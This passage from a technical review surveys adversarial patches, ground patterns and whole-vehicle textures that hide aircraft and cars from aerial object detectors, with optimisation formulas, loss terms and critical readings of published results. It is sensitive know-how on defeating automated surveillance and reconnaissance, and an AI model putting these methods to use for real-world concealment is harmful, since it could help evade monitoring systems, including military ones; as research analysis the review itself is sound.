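The patches were 50, 40 and 30 pixels wide at heights of 50, 70 and 90 metres. A real panel that spans 50 pixels from 50 metres would span 36 from 70 metres and 28 from 90, so the test closely imitates one panel seen from three heights. But the researchers optimised each patch at 50 pixels and then shrank it. Some of the decline may therefore have occurred because the patches weren't optimised for smaller sizes, as well as because they lost detail.

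A second test used smaller versions of the YOLOv8 patch. A patch 20 pixels wide had no measurable effect on YOLOv8, which scored about 99 per cent at both 70 and 90 metres. With a 30-pixel patch, the detector scored 84 per cent at 50 metres, 40 per cent at 70 and 75 per cent at 90. The 30-pixel patch covers a smaller share of a car at 50 metres than at 70, which may explain why it was less effective at 50. But it covers an even larger share at 90 metres and was less effective there than at 70, so greater coverage does not guarantee a stronger attack.

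Shrestha and colleagues found a steeper decline with their simulated decals, again against a model that marks vehicles pixel by pixel. In near-vertical views, the attack success rate was 69 per cent from 19 to 30 metres, 18 per cent from 30 to 40, 7 per cent from 40 to 50, and 4 per cent above 50. They consider this consistent with the band limit. But they had smoothed the decal for 5.6 cm pixels, the size this camera reaches at 40 metres, so most of the pattern should have survived below that height. The fall from 69 to 18 per cent probably has another cause, such as the whole vehicle appearing smaller in the image. Each altitude range also contains only 55 to 68 views of the same few vehicles, so a different mix of vehicles could account for part of the fall.

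### Patches scaled to the target

Several research teams have tried to deal with altitude by changing the patch's size along with the target's. Lu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Scale-Adaptive Adversarial Patch Attack for Remote Sensing Image Aircraft Detection*, wanted one pattern to work on aircraft of very different sizes. A fixed patch that suits a large aircraft would cover a small one completely, and a smaller patch would have little effect on the large one. They therefore resized the patch for each aircraft during optimisation. If w is the width of the aircraft's box and α an adjustable factor, then:

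patch width = α × w ÷ 4

They scaled the height in the same way. With α set to 1, an aircraft 80 pixels wide receives a patch 20 pixels wide, and an aircraft 40 pixels wide receives one 10 pixels wide. In digital tests against YOLOv3, the average precision for aircraft in DOTA images fell from 93.1 to 44.9 per cent. On two other datasets, it fell by 23.9 and 20.2 points.

Samridha Shrestha (not the Shrestha of the decal study), Pathak and Viegas (2023) applied the same idea to drone images from VisDrone in *Towards a Robust Adversarial Patch Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection*. They scaled each patch to 30 per cent of the target's box and rotated it at random by up to 20 degrees either way to imitate changes of viewpoint. They also varied its contrast by up to 20 per cent and altered its brightness, colours and noise. For cars, the mAP of a small YOLOv5 model was 87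 per cent without a patch, 70 per cent with random noise and 27 per cent with the optimised patch. The attack success rate rose from 41 to 78 per cent when the patch grew from 20 to 30 per cent of the box.

The test covered fewer viewpoints than its aim suggests. The rotations turned the patch within the plane of the image but did not tilt it, so there was no foreshortening. The researchers gave one overall result instead of separate figures for each altitude or angle. They also removed objects that filled less than 0.05 per cent of the picture. In a widescreen frame shrunk to 640 pixels wide, that excludes objects smaller than about 11 by 11 pixels, for which the band limit is most severe.

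In *The Vanishing-Truth Patch*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) optimised a single patch to work across a continuous range of object sizes. They reported high success against three YOLO detectors on MAR20, a dataset whose targets vary widely in scale.

Scaling a patch to its target makes it fit but does not remove the band limit. A patch that always covers the same share of a car has a fixed real width s, so ρ grows with g as the camera climbs, and each pixel averages more of the pattern. Only a physically larger pattern could keep ρ constant. To span 36 pixels, a panel would have to be 4.5 metres wide in the LINZ photographs and nearly 11 metres wide in a satellite image with 30 cm pixels. A pattern of that size might fit on a large aircraft but not on a car.

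Zhang, Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attack on Multi-Scale Object Detection for UAV Remote Sensing Images*, tested scaled patches digitally and in print. They photographed objects with a small drone from heights of 25 to 120 metres and, for the digital attacks, resized the patch according to the recorded height. At a confidence threshold of 0.3, the digital attacks' success rate against one detector fell from 91 per cent in the lowest altitude band to 85 in the highest. Against the other detector, it rose from 28 to 64 per cent. Random patches hid no more than about 2 per cent of the objects in any band.

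The printed patches gave very different results. Across more than 7,500 appearances of patched objects for each detector, the attack success rates were:

| Detector | 25–40 m | 45–60 m | 65–80 m | 85–100 m | 105–120 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 45% | 73% | 60% | 24% | 12% |
| YOLOv5 | 44% | 50% | 50% | 9% | 0% |

The band limit alone does not easily explain this collapse, because shrinking a patch digitally also averages away its fine detail, and the shrunken patches still worked at the greatest heights. If the pasted and printed patches covered similar numbers of pixels, enough coarse structure should have survived to fool both detectors. In that case, the more likely causes are effects that digital pasting leaves out, such as altered colours, uneven light, blur and compression. These may do more damage at greater heights, where each patch covers fewer pixels. The printed patches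 were also less effective at 25 to 40 metres than at 45 to 60, so flying lower does not always make an attack stronger.

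## Optimising flat patterns for a roof or the ground

A flat pattern is easier to compute than a texture for a whole vehicle, because software can paste it into ordinary photographs without a three-dimensional model. Many patches for aerial detectors are based on a method that Simen Thys and colleagues published in 2019, which used printed boards to hide the people holding them from the YOLOv2 detector. Adhikari and colleagues adapted the method to aircraft, and Du and colleagues adapted it to cars.

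### The optimisation loop

The program starts with a rectangle of random colours and a set of aerial photographs with every target marked. It then repeats five steps:

1. It pastes a copy of the pattern at every target in a small batch of photographs, scaled to the target.
2. It changes each copy's size, rotation, brightness and contrast slightly at random, and adds noise.
3. It runs the detector on the altered photographs.
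4. It combines the detector's scores with some properties of the pattern into a single number, the loss, which is lower for a better pattern.
5. It calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each colour value of the pattern, and moves every value slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

If P is the pattern, L the loss and η a small step size, the last step is:

new P = P − η × ∂L/∂P

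The detector stays fixed during optimisation. All the targets share one pattern, so each step is a compromise between them. If a colour change helps on a white car but does equal harm on a dark one, the two effects cancel out, so the resulting pattern tends to work on many vehicles.

Adhikari and colleagues ran the loop over about 2,200 images 200 times, which took roughly 30 hours on one consumer graphics card. Du and colleagues used fewer photographs but took them at the places where they planned to test. They took 780 of a side street from a tenth floor and 500 of a car park from a drone. They optimised separate patterns for the two places and tested each digitally on other photographs of the same place, so their digital results don't show how well a pattern would work somewhere else.

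### What the loss rewards

Du and colleagues used this loss for each photograph:

L(P) = highest objectness score + δ × NPS(P) + γ × TV(P)

The weights δ and γ set the importance of two conditions on the pattern, its non-printability score (NPS) and its total variation (TV).

The attack works mainly through the objectness term, which counts only the highest score in each photograph. If three patched cars score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, the next step works on the first car until its score drops below 0.7 and another car takes its place. The optimisation therefore cannot succeed by hiding the easy cars and ignoring the hardest one, but it learns from only one box per photograph at each step. *CBA* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead averages the scores of all detected objects. The average in this example is 0.73, and each step pushes down all three scores. However, the average can fall a long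 way while the detector still finds one of the cars.

The non-printability score penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. It measures how far each pixel's colour is from the nearest colour in a list of printable ones, and adds up the distances:

NPS(P) = Σ (distance from pixel colour to nearest printable colour)

With red, green and blue on a scale from 0 to 1, a vivid green pixel might be (0, 1, 0) and its nearest printable colour (0.1, 0.7, 0.2). That pixel adds √(0.1² + 0.3² + 0.2²), or about 0.37, to the score. A pixel the printer can match exactly adds nothing.

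Total variation penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. For each colour channel, with p the value of a pixel:

TV(P) = Σ √((p − pixel below)² + (p − pixel to the right)²)

In a chequerboard with squares one pixel wide, every pixel differs by 1 from each of the two neighbours it is compared with, so it adds √2, or 1.41, to the total variation term. If the squares are ten pixels wide, most pixels match their neighbours and the average contribution falls to 0.19. Minimising this term therefore favours broad areas of colour, which a distant camera is more likely to record.

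Woo and Lee varied γ, the weight of the smoothness term, for strips of pattern on the ground around a car, and measured the average fall in objectness in digital tests. With no smoothness term, the strips reduced objectness by 33 per cent, not much better than the 21 per cent for random colours. The reduction was 81 per cent at a weight of 1 and 79 per cent at 2.5, but only 54 per cent at 20 and 47 per cent at 40. The patterns were not printed or photographed for this test, so smoothness must also help the optimisation itself. This is probably because the software shrinks the pattern when pasting it, which removes fine detail much as distance does.

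With a smoothness weight of 40, the strips were almost a single colour, yet they worked better than strips with no smoothness term. Their effect may therefore come more from their overall colour and contrast with the road than from the details of the design.

The value of the non-printability term is less clear. Woo and Lee kept its weight fixed. Lian and colleagues left the term out, and their printed patterns still hid model aircraft from several detectors. They kept the smoothness term, and setting its weight very low or very high weakened the attack in tests with printed patterns.

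### Averaging over viewing conditions

The random changes in the loop follow the method of Anish Athalye and colleagues, who called it Expectation over Transformation (EOT). If x is a photograph, t a random transformation and E the average over both, the aim is:

choose P to minimise E[L(x, t(P))]

Nobody can test every combination of photograph, angle and lighting, so each pass through the loop uses a few chosen at random. Over thousands of passes, the small steps approximate gradient descent on the average loss across all combinations.

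Suppose a car can appear at three equally likely rotations and is detected when its score is above 0.5. One pattern lowers the score to 0.1 at the first rotation but leaves it at 0.9 at the other two, an average of 0.63. A second pattern lowers the score to 0.45 at all three, which hides the car in every view. EOT minimises the average score, so it selects the second pattern. But the pattern with the lowest average does not always hide the car most often. A third pattern with scores of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9 would average 0.33, so EOT would select it over the second even though the car would be detected at one of the three rotations.

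The range of transformations affects the finished pattern. Du and colleagues rotated their patches by up to 20 degrees either way, to allow for imprecise placement. They also varied contrast by up to 20 per cent and brightness by up to a tenth of the full scale, and added noise of up to a tenth of the full scale. Adhikari and colleagues rotated theirs through the full 360 degrees, and their finished patches consist mostly of rings. A ring looks the same after any rotation, so it suits an attack that has to work at every heading.

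Optimising a patch under more simulated conditions does not always help. Du and colleagues optimised some roof patches with simulated snow, rain, fog, autumn leaves and changes in sunlight. Even on test images with the same kinds of weather, these patches reduced objectness less than patches optimised without it, by 56 per cent compared with 62 in the street and 69 compared with 77 in the car park. Woo and Lee found the same ranking in their own objectness results and suggest that different kinds of weather require conflicting changes to the pattern. The simulation settings may also have been too harsh. In one of the seven equally likely conditions, the software multiplied the lightness of the whole image by a random factor between 0 and 1, so some training images were nearly black and could do very little to improve the pattern.

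### Size, position, number and colour: the 2020 aircraft study

Adhikari and colleagues used this loop to compare five arrangements of patches on or beside aircraft. They optimised the patches with full knowledge of the detector, YOLOv2, and tested them digitally on about 850 images. They used YOLOv2's detections of aircraft in the original images as the ground truth, so its AP without a patch was 100 per cent by definition. For each arrangement, they also tested random noise of the same size.

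| Arrangement | Share of the aircraft's box | AP with noise | AP with optimised pattern | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large patch on the aircraft | 4% | 52.6% | 5.6% | 47 points |
| Small patch on the aircraft | 1% | 94.0% | 37.8% | 56 points |
| Two smaller patches on the aircraft | 1.1% in total | 95.4% | 48.9% | 46 points |
| Small patch with muted colours | 1% | 94.3% | 77.4% | 17 points |
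| Large patch beside the aircraft | 4% | 99.0% | 83.3% | 16 points |

The large patch on the aircraft was the strongest, but nearly half of its effect came from covering the aircraft. The small patch covered a quarter of that area and gained more from its pattern. In one example, with a detection threshold of 0.4, fighter jets with random patches mostly scored between 0.45 and 0.78. With optimised patches, all but one scored 0.04 or less, and the exception scored 0.14, so none of these jets would have been detected even if the threshold had been halved.

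Splitting the pattern in two made it slightly weaker, although two small sheets might fit an uneven surface better than one. Moving the large patch off the aircraft removed most of its effect. The muted patch also lost most of its advantage over noise. To produce it, the researchers added a penalty for colourfulness, based on ratings by human viewers, to the loss:

colourfulness = √(σ²rg + σ²yb) + 0.3 × √(μ²rg + μ²yb)

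Here rg is red minus green, yb is the average of red and green minus blue, and σ and μ are the standard deviation and mean of each across the patch. A grey patch scores zero. The result shows that this detector was sensitive to strong colours, but the team reported only one muted design, so the result does not show how far an attacker could reduce the colour before the effect weakened. Later researchers have tried harder to make patterns blend in.

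A patch also worked best at the size the team had optimised it for. When they shrank the large pattern to the size of the small one, AP fell only to 70.3 per cent, whereas the pattern designed at that size reduced it to 37.8 per cent.

The patches are physically larger than their share of the bounding box suggests. An Airbus A320 is about 38 metres long, with a wingspan of about 36 metres and a fuselage 4 metres wide. A large patch on it would be more than 7 metres across and hang over both sides of the fuselage. The small patch would be about as wide as the fuselage, which is curved, whereas the digital patch was flat.

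YOLOv2 was also an unusually easy target. Lian and colleagues later used Thys's method to optimise a patch against each of ten detectors, and pasted the patches onto aircraft. AP fell to 10 per cent for YOLOv2, but only to 47 per cent for Faster R-CNN, 63 per cent for YOLOv3 and 82 per cent for a detector built on the Swin Transformer. The 2020 figures are good evidence of how the arrangements compare against one old detector, but little evidence of how well the same patches would hide aircraft from newer ones.

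### Why the surroundings matter

A detector calculates each score from an area of the image that is usually larger than the object. In its training images, most cars are on tarmac and most aircraft are on runways or aprons, so the detector can learn to treat the surroundings as evidence. The surroundings may matter more in overhead images, where the object fills few pixels. They also determine how clearly the object's outline stands out.

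*Contextual Adversarial Attack Against Aerial Detection in the Physical World* (2023), an earlier and shorter paper from the *CBA* team, supports this with maps of the image areas that most influenced a detector's output. The maps highlighted the ground around aircraft as well as the aircraft themselves, but they do not show that changing the ground would hide anything.

Woo and Lee's control test is more direct. They digitally placed three strips of random colours, with no optimised pattern, on the ground around each car, and the detector's mAP fell from 56 to 27 per cent. Objectness fell by only 21 per cent in the same test, so some of the loss in mAP may have come from misplaced or extra boxes, but the surroundings clearly affected the detector.

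Patterned ground also removes the need to attach a patch to each object. *Universal Physical Adversarial Attack via Background Image* (2022) proposes placing objects on a single patterned background that works for all of them, because attaching patches is awkward when the objects have complex shapes.

### Contextual background attacks

Lian and colleagues call their version a contextual background attack. They photographed a model aircraft on a black backdrop and extracted its outline. The optimisation changed only the pixels outside the outline, so the result was a patterned sheet with an untouched aircraft in the middle. If M is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside it, then:

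sheet = M × aircraft + (1 − M) × pattern

The team could not paste this sheet under the aircraft in existing photographs, because the aircraft varied in shape and viewing angle and the pattern would have covered parts of them. Instead, they pasted the complete sheet beside each aircraft. The loss included both the aircraft on the sheet and the real one next to it, so the pattern had to suppress detections on and around the sheet.

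For the physical test, the researchers placed 18 model aircraft, at a scale of 1:400, on printed patterns. They optimised a separate pattern against each detector. The shorter paper gives every aircraft's score for four detectors, treating scores below 0.2 as zero, so readers can count the aircraft each detector missed. It also compares the background patterns with a patch placed on the aircraft, taken from the team's *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*.

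| Detector | Mean score, no pattern | Mean score, patch on aircraft | Aircraft hidden by patch | Mean score, patterned ground | Aircraft hidden by ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 2 of 18 | 0.00 | 18 of 18 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1.00 | 0.50 | 7 of 18 | 0.26 | 11 of 18 |
| Swin Transformer | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1 of 18 | 0.02 | 17 of 18 |
| FreeAnchor | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1 of 18 | 0.00 | 18 of 18 |

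The patterned ground was much more effective than the patch against three of the four detectors. The mean score for Faster R-CNN was 0.26, but the detector missed 11 aircraft completely and still found four with scores above 0.9. The longer paper includes the same results in a comparison of 16 detectors. The patterned ground hid all 18 aircraft from ten of the detectors, and the highest mean score for any of the other six was 0.44. The patterns also worked against detectors not used in the optimisation, and the team reports that they still worked under different lighting and from different angles.

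Several features of the test favoured the patterned ground, which covered far more area than the patch. To check whether size and position explained the difference, Lian and colleagues printed their earlier patch design at the same size and in the same place, and it barely affected the detector. This is useful evidence that the pattern matters, but they had optimised the older design for a different arrangement. Their main comparisons also lack a plain or random sheet of equal size, so they do not show how much of the success rate is due to the optimised pattern rather than to the sheet itself.

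Aircraft also suit this attack unusually well. An A320 fills only about a quarter of its bounding box, and the patterned ground between its wings, nose and tail fills the rest. A car fills nearly all of a box aligned with it, so the pattern lies almost entirely outside the box. Success with aircraft is therefore weak evidence that the same method would hide cars.

The physical attack seems to have been so strong because the sheets enclosed the aircraft, rather than just lying near it. In a digital test, the team pasted the sheets beside aircraft, as in training. Against the detectors used to optimise them, the sheets left AP at between 29 and 75 per cent of its original value. The team's earlier patch, also placed beside the aircraft, lowered AP further against eight of the ten detectors.

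The model aircraft stood on smooth prints about 10 centimetres wide. A square sheet large enough for a full-size A320 would measure about 38 metres a side and cover more than 1,400 square metres, a fifth of a football pitch. It would have to lie flat, stay clean and keep its colours outdoors.

Later work has tried to improve the trade-off between strength, area and visibility. *Physical Adversarial Background Patch Against Aerial Object Detection Based on Pareto Efficiency* (Woo and Lee, 2025) presents a method for balancing attack strength against patch area. A design is Pareto-efficient if no alternative is better on one measure without being worse on another. In the 2020 aircraft results, for example, the large and small patches on the aircraft are both efficient, since the large one is stronger and the small one uses less area. The large patch beside the aircraft is not efficient, because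 the small patch on the aircraft was both smaller and stronger. Someone still has to choose among the efficient designs by deciding how much extra area a stronger effect is worth.

*Dual Ensemble Enhanced Physical Attacks on Aerial Detection* (2025) divides a background pattern into two segments and optimises each against a different detector, so that the full pattern does not depend on the weaknesses of one model. Yan, Wang and colleagues, in *Background Attack Based on Visual Concealment for Remote Sensing Object Detection*, try to make the ground pattern less obvious to people.

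### Choosing between the roof and the ground

Cars allow a closer comparison of the two placements. Du and colleagues designed a roof patch the size of an A0 poster, 1.19 by 0.84 metres. For the ground they designed three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, along both sides and one end of the car, with the other end open so that a driver could enter. Woo and Lee repeated the digital street test and added a version with only the two side strips. These are their results for patterns optimised without weather, where the mAP without any pattern was 56 per cent:

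| Placement | Pattern area | Fall in objectness, random colours | Fall in objectness, optimised | mAP, random colours | mAP, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 1.0 m² | 29% | 73% | 20% | 6% |
| Three strips on the ground | 1.9 m² | 21% | 86% | 27% | 7% |
| Two strips on the ground | 1.3 m² | 16% | 67% | 40% | 11% |

The three strips on the ground reduced objectness most, but they used nearly twice the area of the roof patch. The roof patch reduced mAP slightly more. It lowered mAP by 50 points when optimised and by 36 with random colours. Optimisation made a bigger difference on the ground, where the strips could not reduce detection simply by covering the car. Removing the strip at the end of the car weakened the attack by both measures, which suggests that enclosing the target matters for cars as well.

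In Du and colleagues' outdoor trial, however, the roof patches reduced objectness more than the ground strips. Woo and Lee attribute this to the exact alignment a ground pattern needs. In a digital test, the software places every strip correctly beside its car. On a real street, the driver may stop half a metre to one side, and the aerial view may not be vertical. A roof patch keeps its position on the car in either case.

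The height of the car makes a slanted view worse. A car of height h, viewed at a nadir angle θ, hides a band of ground behind it:

hidden width = h × tan θ

A boxy car 1.5 metres high hides a band of ground 26 centimetres wide when the camera views it from 10 degrees off vertical, and 87 centimetres wide at 30 degrees. A strip 20 centimetres wide lying against the far side of the car would therefore disappear at only 10 degrees, while the roof patch would keep more than 98 per cent of its apparent length. The car's shadow, which extends 1.5 metres when the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, can also cover one of the strips.

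Narrow strips also reach the band limit at smaller pixel sizes than the roof patch does. A 20-centimetre strip is less than four pixels wide at 5.6 cm per pixel, less than two in the LINZ photographs, and less than one in a satellite image with 30 cm pixels. The short side of the roof patch would span about 15, 7 and 3 pixels at those resolutions. Colour changes along the strip's length might survive, but any design across its width would not.

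A roof patch moves with the car, whereas a ground pattern stays in place and different vehicles can use it in turn, provided there is free space around them. Du and colleagues did not optimise ground strips for their car park because the cars were parked so close together that the strips would have covered neighbouring vehicles.

The surroundings affect both placements, but they affect ground strips more than roof patches. The painted metal around a roof patch stays fairly constant. Ground strips cover only a narrow part of the scene, and the detector also processes the road surface, kerbs and shadows beyond them. A pattern optimised on grey tarmac may therefore be less effective on grass or gravel. A sheet large enough to fill the detector's view around the target would reduce this dependence, but a person looking at the same image would notice it much more easily.

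## Textures that cover a whole vehicle

A poster-sized roof patch covers about 1 square metre, or 64 pixels in the LINZ photographs, while a car seen from directly above covers about 8 square metres, or about 520 pixels. An adversarial texture can use nearly all of the car's pixels because it wraps over the roof, bonnet, boot and sides. Computing a texture is harder than computing a patch because the software has to predict how a flat design will look on curved bodywork as the lighting changes and the car turns.

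### How the gradient reaches the texture

The computation starts from a mesh of the vehicle and a texture map, which is an ordinary flat image. A set of coordinates called a UV map links each face of the mesh to a piece of that image, much as a sewing pattern links pieces of flat cloth to the parts of a coat. The program then repeats a cycle similar to the one for flat patches, but it renders the pattern instead of pasting it:

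1. It chooses a vehicle, the direction the vehicle faces, a camera position and a background photograph with no vehicles in it.
2. A differentiable renderer draws the vehicle. For each pixel, it finds the face that the camera sees there, looks up the colour in the texture map and adjusts it for the light.
3. The program lays the drawn vehicle over the background.
4. It runs the detector on the combined image, calculates the loss and adjusts the texture to lower it, as with a patch.

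If T is the texture, R(T) the drawn vehicle, and M a mask equal to 1 on the vehicle and 0 elsewhere, the combined image I is:

I = M × R(T) + (1 − M) × background

To find the adjustment, the program uses the chain rule from calculus, added up over all the pixels:

∂L/∂T = Σ (∂L/∂I × ∂I/∂T)

The detector supplies the first factor, which is how the loss responds to each pixel. The renderer supplies the second, which is how each pixel responds to the texture. Suppose a pixel takes 60 per cent of its colour from texture element A and 40 per cent from element B, and shading reduces the result to 80 per cent of its full brightness:

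pixel = 0.8 × (0.6A + 0.4B)

If the loss rises by 0.5 for each unit of pixel brightness, it rises by 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24 for each unit of A and by 0.16 for each unit of B. The program therefore darkens both elements, A more than B. No pixel in this image shows the far side of the car, so the program adjusts the elements there only when it uses another image that shows that side.

Most rendering software produces the picture without the second factor, so a researcher can use it to test a finished texture but not to compute one in this way.

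### What full coverage gains

A texture still works on the parts of the vehicle that come into view as the camera tilts. If a boxy car is 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high, and a camera views it from one side at a nadir angle θ, then:

apparent width = 1.8 × cos θ + 1.5 × sin θ

The first term is the roof's contribution to the car's apparent width, and the second is the side's. The side makes up 23 per cent of that width at 20 degrees and 59 per cent at 60 degrees.

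Rendering also accounts for effects that pasting misses. In *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2024) point out that many earlier methods added lighting effects only after drawing the vehicle as a flat image. These methods cannot reproduce the shadow that one part of a car casts on another, or show a glossy panel reflecting more light than a matt one. Their renderer varies the light sources and the surface's reflectivity while it draws the vehicle.

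Some evidence that coverage matters comes from attempts to hide drones. In *Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Deep-Learning Based UAV Detection*, Quaranta (2025) tried to hide them from three YOLO detectors. A pattern repeated across the drone's whole surface was far more effective than the same pattern used as a single patch. The size of the gain may not carry over to vehicles, because a drone against the sky is a very different target from a car on tarmac.

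A texture that covers a whole vehicle has to be fitted accurately, because each part of it belongs at one place on the vehicle. It is also expensive to apply. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues use an estimate of $2,000 or more for a full-colour vinyl wrap.

### Ground-level origins

*R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) traces the main steps in the earlier work on self-driving cars. Yang Zhang and colleagues had no differentiable renderer for CAMOU (2019), so they trained a neural network to imitate rendering and used it to compute the texture. Others used a genetic algorithm, which varies designs at random and keeps the best ones. Later researchers switched to differentiable renderers. FCA (2022) used one to make a texture that covers the full vehicle, so that the attack would still work when the car was partly hidden or far away.

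FCA assigns a separate colour to every spot on the car. This gives the optimisation great freedom but also a very large number of values to set, and Li and colleagues report that such textures are hard to optimise well. DTA (2022) and ACTIVE (2023), both by Naufal Suryanto and colleagues, instead repeat a smaller pattern over the surface. ACTIVE projects the pattern from three perpendicular directions, so one design can fit many vehicles. Li and colleagues object that both methods work on flat images of the car, so the pattern can have the wrong shape on curved panels.

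A repeating pattern also has to work wherever the camera cuts it off. One solution is an expandable texture, which can cover a surface of any size. Zhanhao Hu and colleagues made such textures by toroidal cropping, in which the program treats the pattern's left edge as joined to its right and its top as joined to its bottom. It then optimises randomly chosen sections, including ones that cross the joins. Copies of the finished pattern fit together without a seam, and someone applying it doesn't need to line it up with particular parts of the object.

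A small repeating unit can lose much of its design in aerial images. A unit 50 cm wide spans 18 pixels in a drone image with 2.8 cm pixels, but only 4 in the LINZ photographs. A larger unit would keep more of its design, but fewer complete copies would fit on a car, so alignment would matter again.

### A texture for aerial photographs

Yeghiazaryan and colleagues adapted whole-vehicle textures to images with 12.5 cm pixels to find out how much less effective an attack is when its design has to be practical for a real vehicle. They revised the study in September 2025.

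The team created its vehicles with a generative network that produces 3D car models. For backgrounds, they used Google Maps satellite images of the same part of New Zealand as the LINZ photographs and removed the real vehicles by hand. They drew the cars with PyTorch3D, a fast differentiable renderer. The cars came out sharper than those in real aerial photographs, so the team blurred them. To choose the amount of blur, they trained detectors on images with different amounts and checked which detectors did best on real photographs.

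In the team's rendered test images, the camera was always within 20 degrees of vertical. This suits aerial survey photographs, but drones often photograph vehicles from much lower angles, which the results do not cover.

The optimisation attacked three detectors together: RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5. Du and colleagues had lowered the highest objectness score in each photograph, but these three detectors do not all produce such a score. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues instead used the loss with which each detector had been trained, and told the program that the correct answer for every image was "no vehicles". If Fᵢ is the training loss of detector Dᵢ, λᵢ its weight, E the average over rendered images I, and ∅ an empty list of vehicles, then:

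L = Σ λᵢ × E[Fᵢ(Dᵢ(I), ∅)]

Any box that a detector draws on the car counts as an error, and the program changes the texture to reduce these errors. The detectors' raw losses differed greatly in size, so the team weighted them to keep one detector from dominating. For most of the textures, the weights were 0.02 for RetinaNet and 10 for Faster R-CNN.

Each image used in the optimisation contained only one car, because using several textured cars close together might have produced a design that worked only in groups. All the car models shared one texture, so the design could not depend on the shape of a particular car. One pass through the images took three hours on a single graphics card, and each texture needed two or three passes.

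### Limits on blocks, painted area and colours

With no limits, the texture was an image of 512 by 512 elements, each less than 1 cm wide on the car's roof. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues then tested three restrictions, separately and together:

- **Blocks:** The texture consists of squares about 15 cm wide, which someone could apply as stickers or paint by hand. This reduces the number of adjustable colour values from 786,432 to 3,072.
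- **Painted area:** The texture leaves the windows and some other parts clear, so that someone can still drive the car.
- **Colours:** The texture uses only five colours. In one version the program chooses the colours as well as where they go. In the other, the colours are fixed in advance and the program only arranges them. The team obtained the fixed colours by sorting the pixels of the background images into five groups, so they are typical colours of the local ground.

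The colour limit is awkward for gradient methods, because a choice between five colours cannot change by a small amount. The team therefore gave each texture element five probabilities, one for each colour, and drew it as a blend in those proportions. Before each drawing, a formula pushed the probabilities towards the most likely colour. If p is the probability of one colour and τ a number below 1:

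sharpened p = p^(1/τ) ÷ Σ p^(1/τ)

With τ at 0.5, for example, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31. The team applied the formula twice, which here gives 0.84 and 0.16. The blend is then close to a single colour but can still change gradually. At the end, the program gives each element its most likely colour.

The researchers computed twelve textures, one for each combination of two choices for blocks, two for painted area and three for colour (unlimited, learned or fixed). They rated the textures' practicality on a scale based on cost, installation and use of the vehicle. The texture with all three limits and fixed colours scored highest, at +3, and the texture with no limits scored −3.

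### Results in two renderers

The team tested each texture on 5,000 new images rendered in PyTorch3D. For a second test, they used Blender, a more realistic renderer, to place 2,096 cars on LINZ photographs from which software had removed the real vehicles.

The table gives the effective attack success rate (EASR), which subtracts newly found cars from newly missed ones. Each figure is the mean for three detectors tested separately.

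| Texture | PyTorch3D | Blender |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 95.8% | 70.0% |
| Blocks | 94.8% | 63.8% |
| Five learned colours | 92.6% | 74.7% |
| Five fixed colours | 37.2% | 56.0% |
| Windows clear | 75.8% | 44.4% |
| Windows clear, blocks, five learned colours | 68.4% | 42.2% |
| Windows clear, blocks, five fixed colours (most practical) | 12.7% | 44.6% |
| Random blocks in five fixed colours, whole vehicle | 3.2% | 20.2% |

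Restricting the texture to blocks weakens the attack only slightly, as the image's limited resolution would suggest. Each pixel covers about 13 elements of the unrestricted texture in each direction, so the image could not have recorded most of the fine detail. A block 15 cm wide is slightly larger than the area one pixel covers.

Leaving the windows clear reduced EASR much more, by 20 points in PyTorch3D and 26 in Blender. The texture then covers less of the car, and the windscreen and rear window look normal. From above, the dark glass at each end of the roof may be one of the clearest signs that an object is a car.

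When the number of colours was limited, the choice of colours mattered more than how many there were. Five learned colours did almost as well as an unlimited range in PyTorch3D and slightly better in Blender. Five fixed colours reduced EASR by 59 points in PyTorch3D, but by only 14 in Blender.

When any colour was allowed, the program tended to produce extremes such as pure red or pure green. The team computed this texture several times from different random starts and got very similar designs. They found the same intense colours in the patches of Du and colleagues, although fewer in patches optimised with simulated weather. Such colours are hard to print, and people notice them easily.

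In RetinaNet's internal representations, textured cars fell between ordinary cars and empty backgrounds. The textures had therefore moved the cars towards the background without making them match it.

### Why the practical texture did better in Blender

Attacks normally weaken outside the simulation that produced them, and all eight textures with unlimited or learned colours had a lower EASR in Blender. The EASR increased for all four textures with fixed colours, including the most practical texture, for which it rose from 12.7 to 44.6 per cent.

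Part of the rise comes from the detectors being weaker in Blender, rather than from the optimised design. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues had trained these detectors on 30,000 PyTorch3D images, so their average precision on ordinary cars in that renderer was above 99 per cent. On ordinary cars in Blender, it was 79 per cent for RetinaNet, 86 for Faster R-CNN and 98 for YOLOv5. If more cars in Blender score only just above the threshold, almost any odd paint scheme will push some of them below it.

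Attack success rose by 17 points from PyTorch3D to Blender for the random texture with blocks in the fixed colours, and by 32 points for the most practical texture. Unfamiliarity could therefore explain about half of the practical texture's rise. The practical texture's attack success was 24 points higher than the random one's in Blender, compared with about 10 points higher in PyTorch3D. Its true advantage may be larger, because the random texture also covered the windows, and a fairer control would have left them clear.

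The fixed colours themselves could explain some of the rest. They came from the ground in the same area, and Blender's lighting and backgrounds may have made them blend in better. The textures with free colours may have depended on quirks of PyTorch3D that Blender lacks. The team did not test either explanation.

Chance probably affected the results too. A texture with clear windows and five fixed colours, but no blocks, had an EASR of 26.4 per cent in Blender. Adding blocks raised this to 44.6 per cent, even though blocks can only restrict the program's choices. For textures that covered the windows, the same change made almost no difference (56.0 and 55.9 per cent). The test used more than 2,000 cars, so the 18-point gap is unlikely to come from the choice of cars. But each combination had only one texture, and a second run could have produced a better or worse design. The 44.6 per cent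 figure is therefore an uncertain guide to what the three limits allow in general.

### Detectors trained on real photographs

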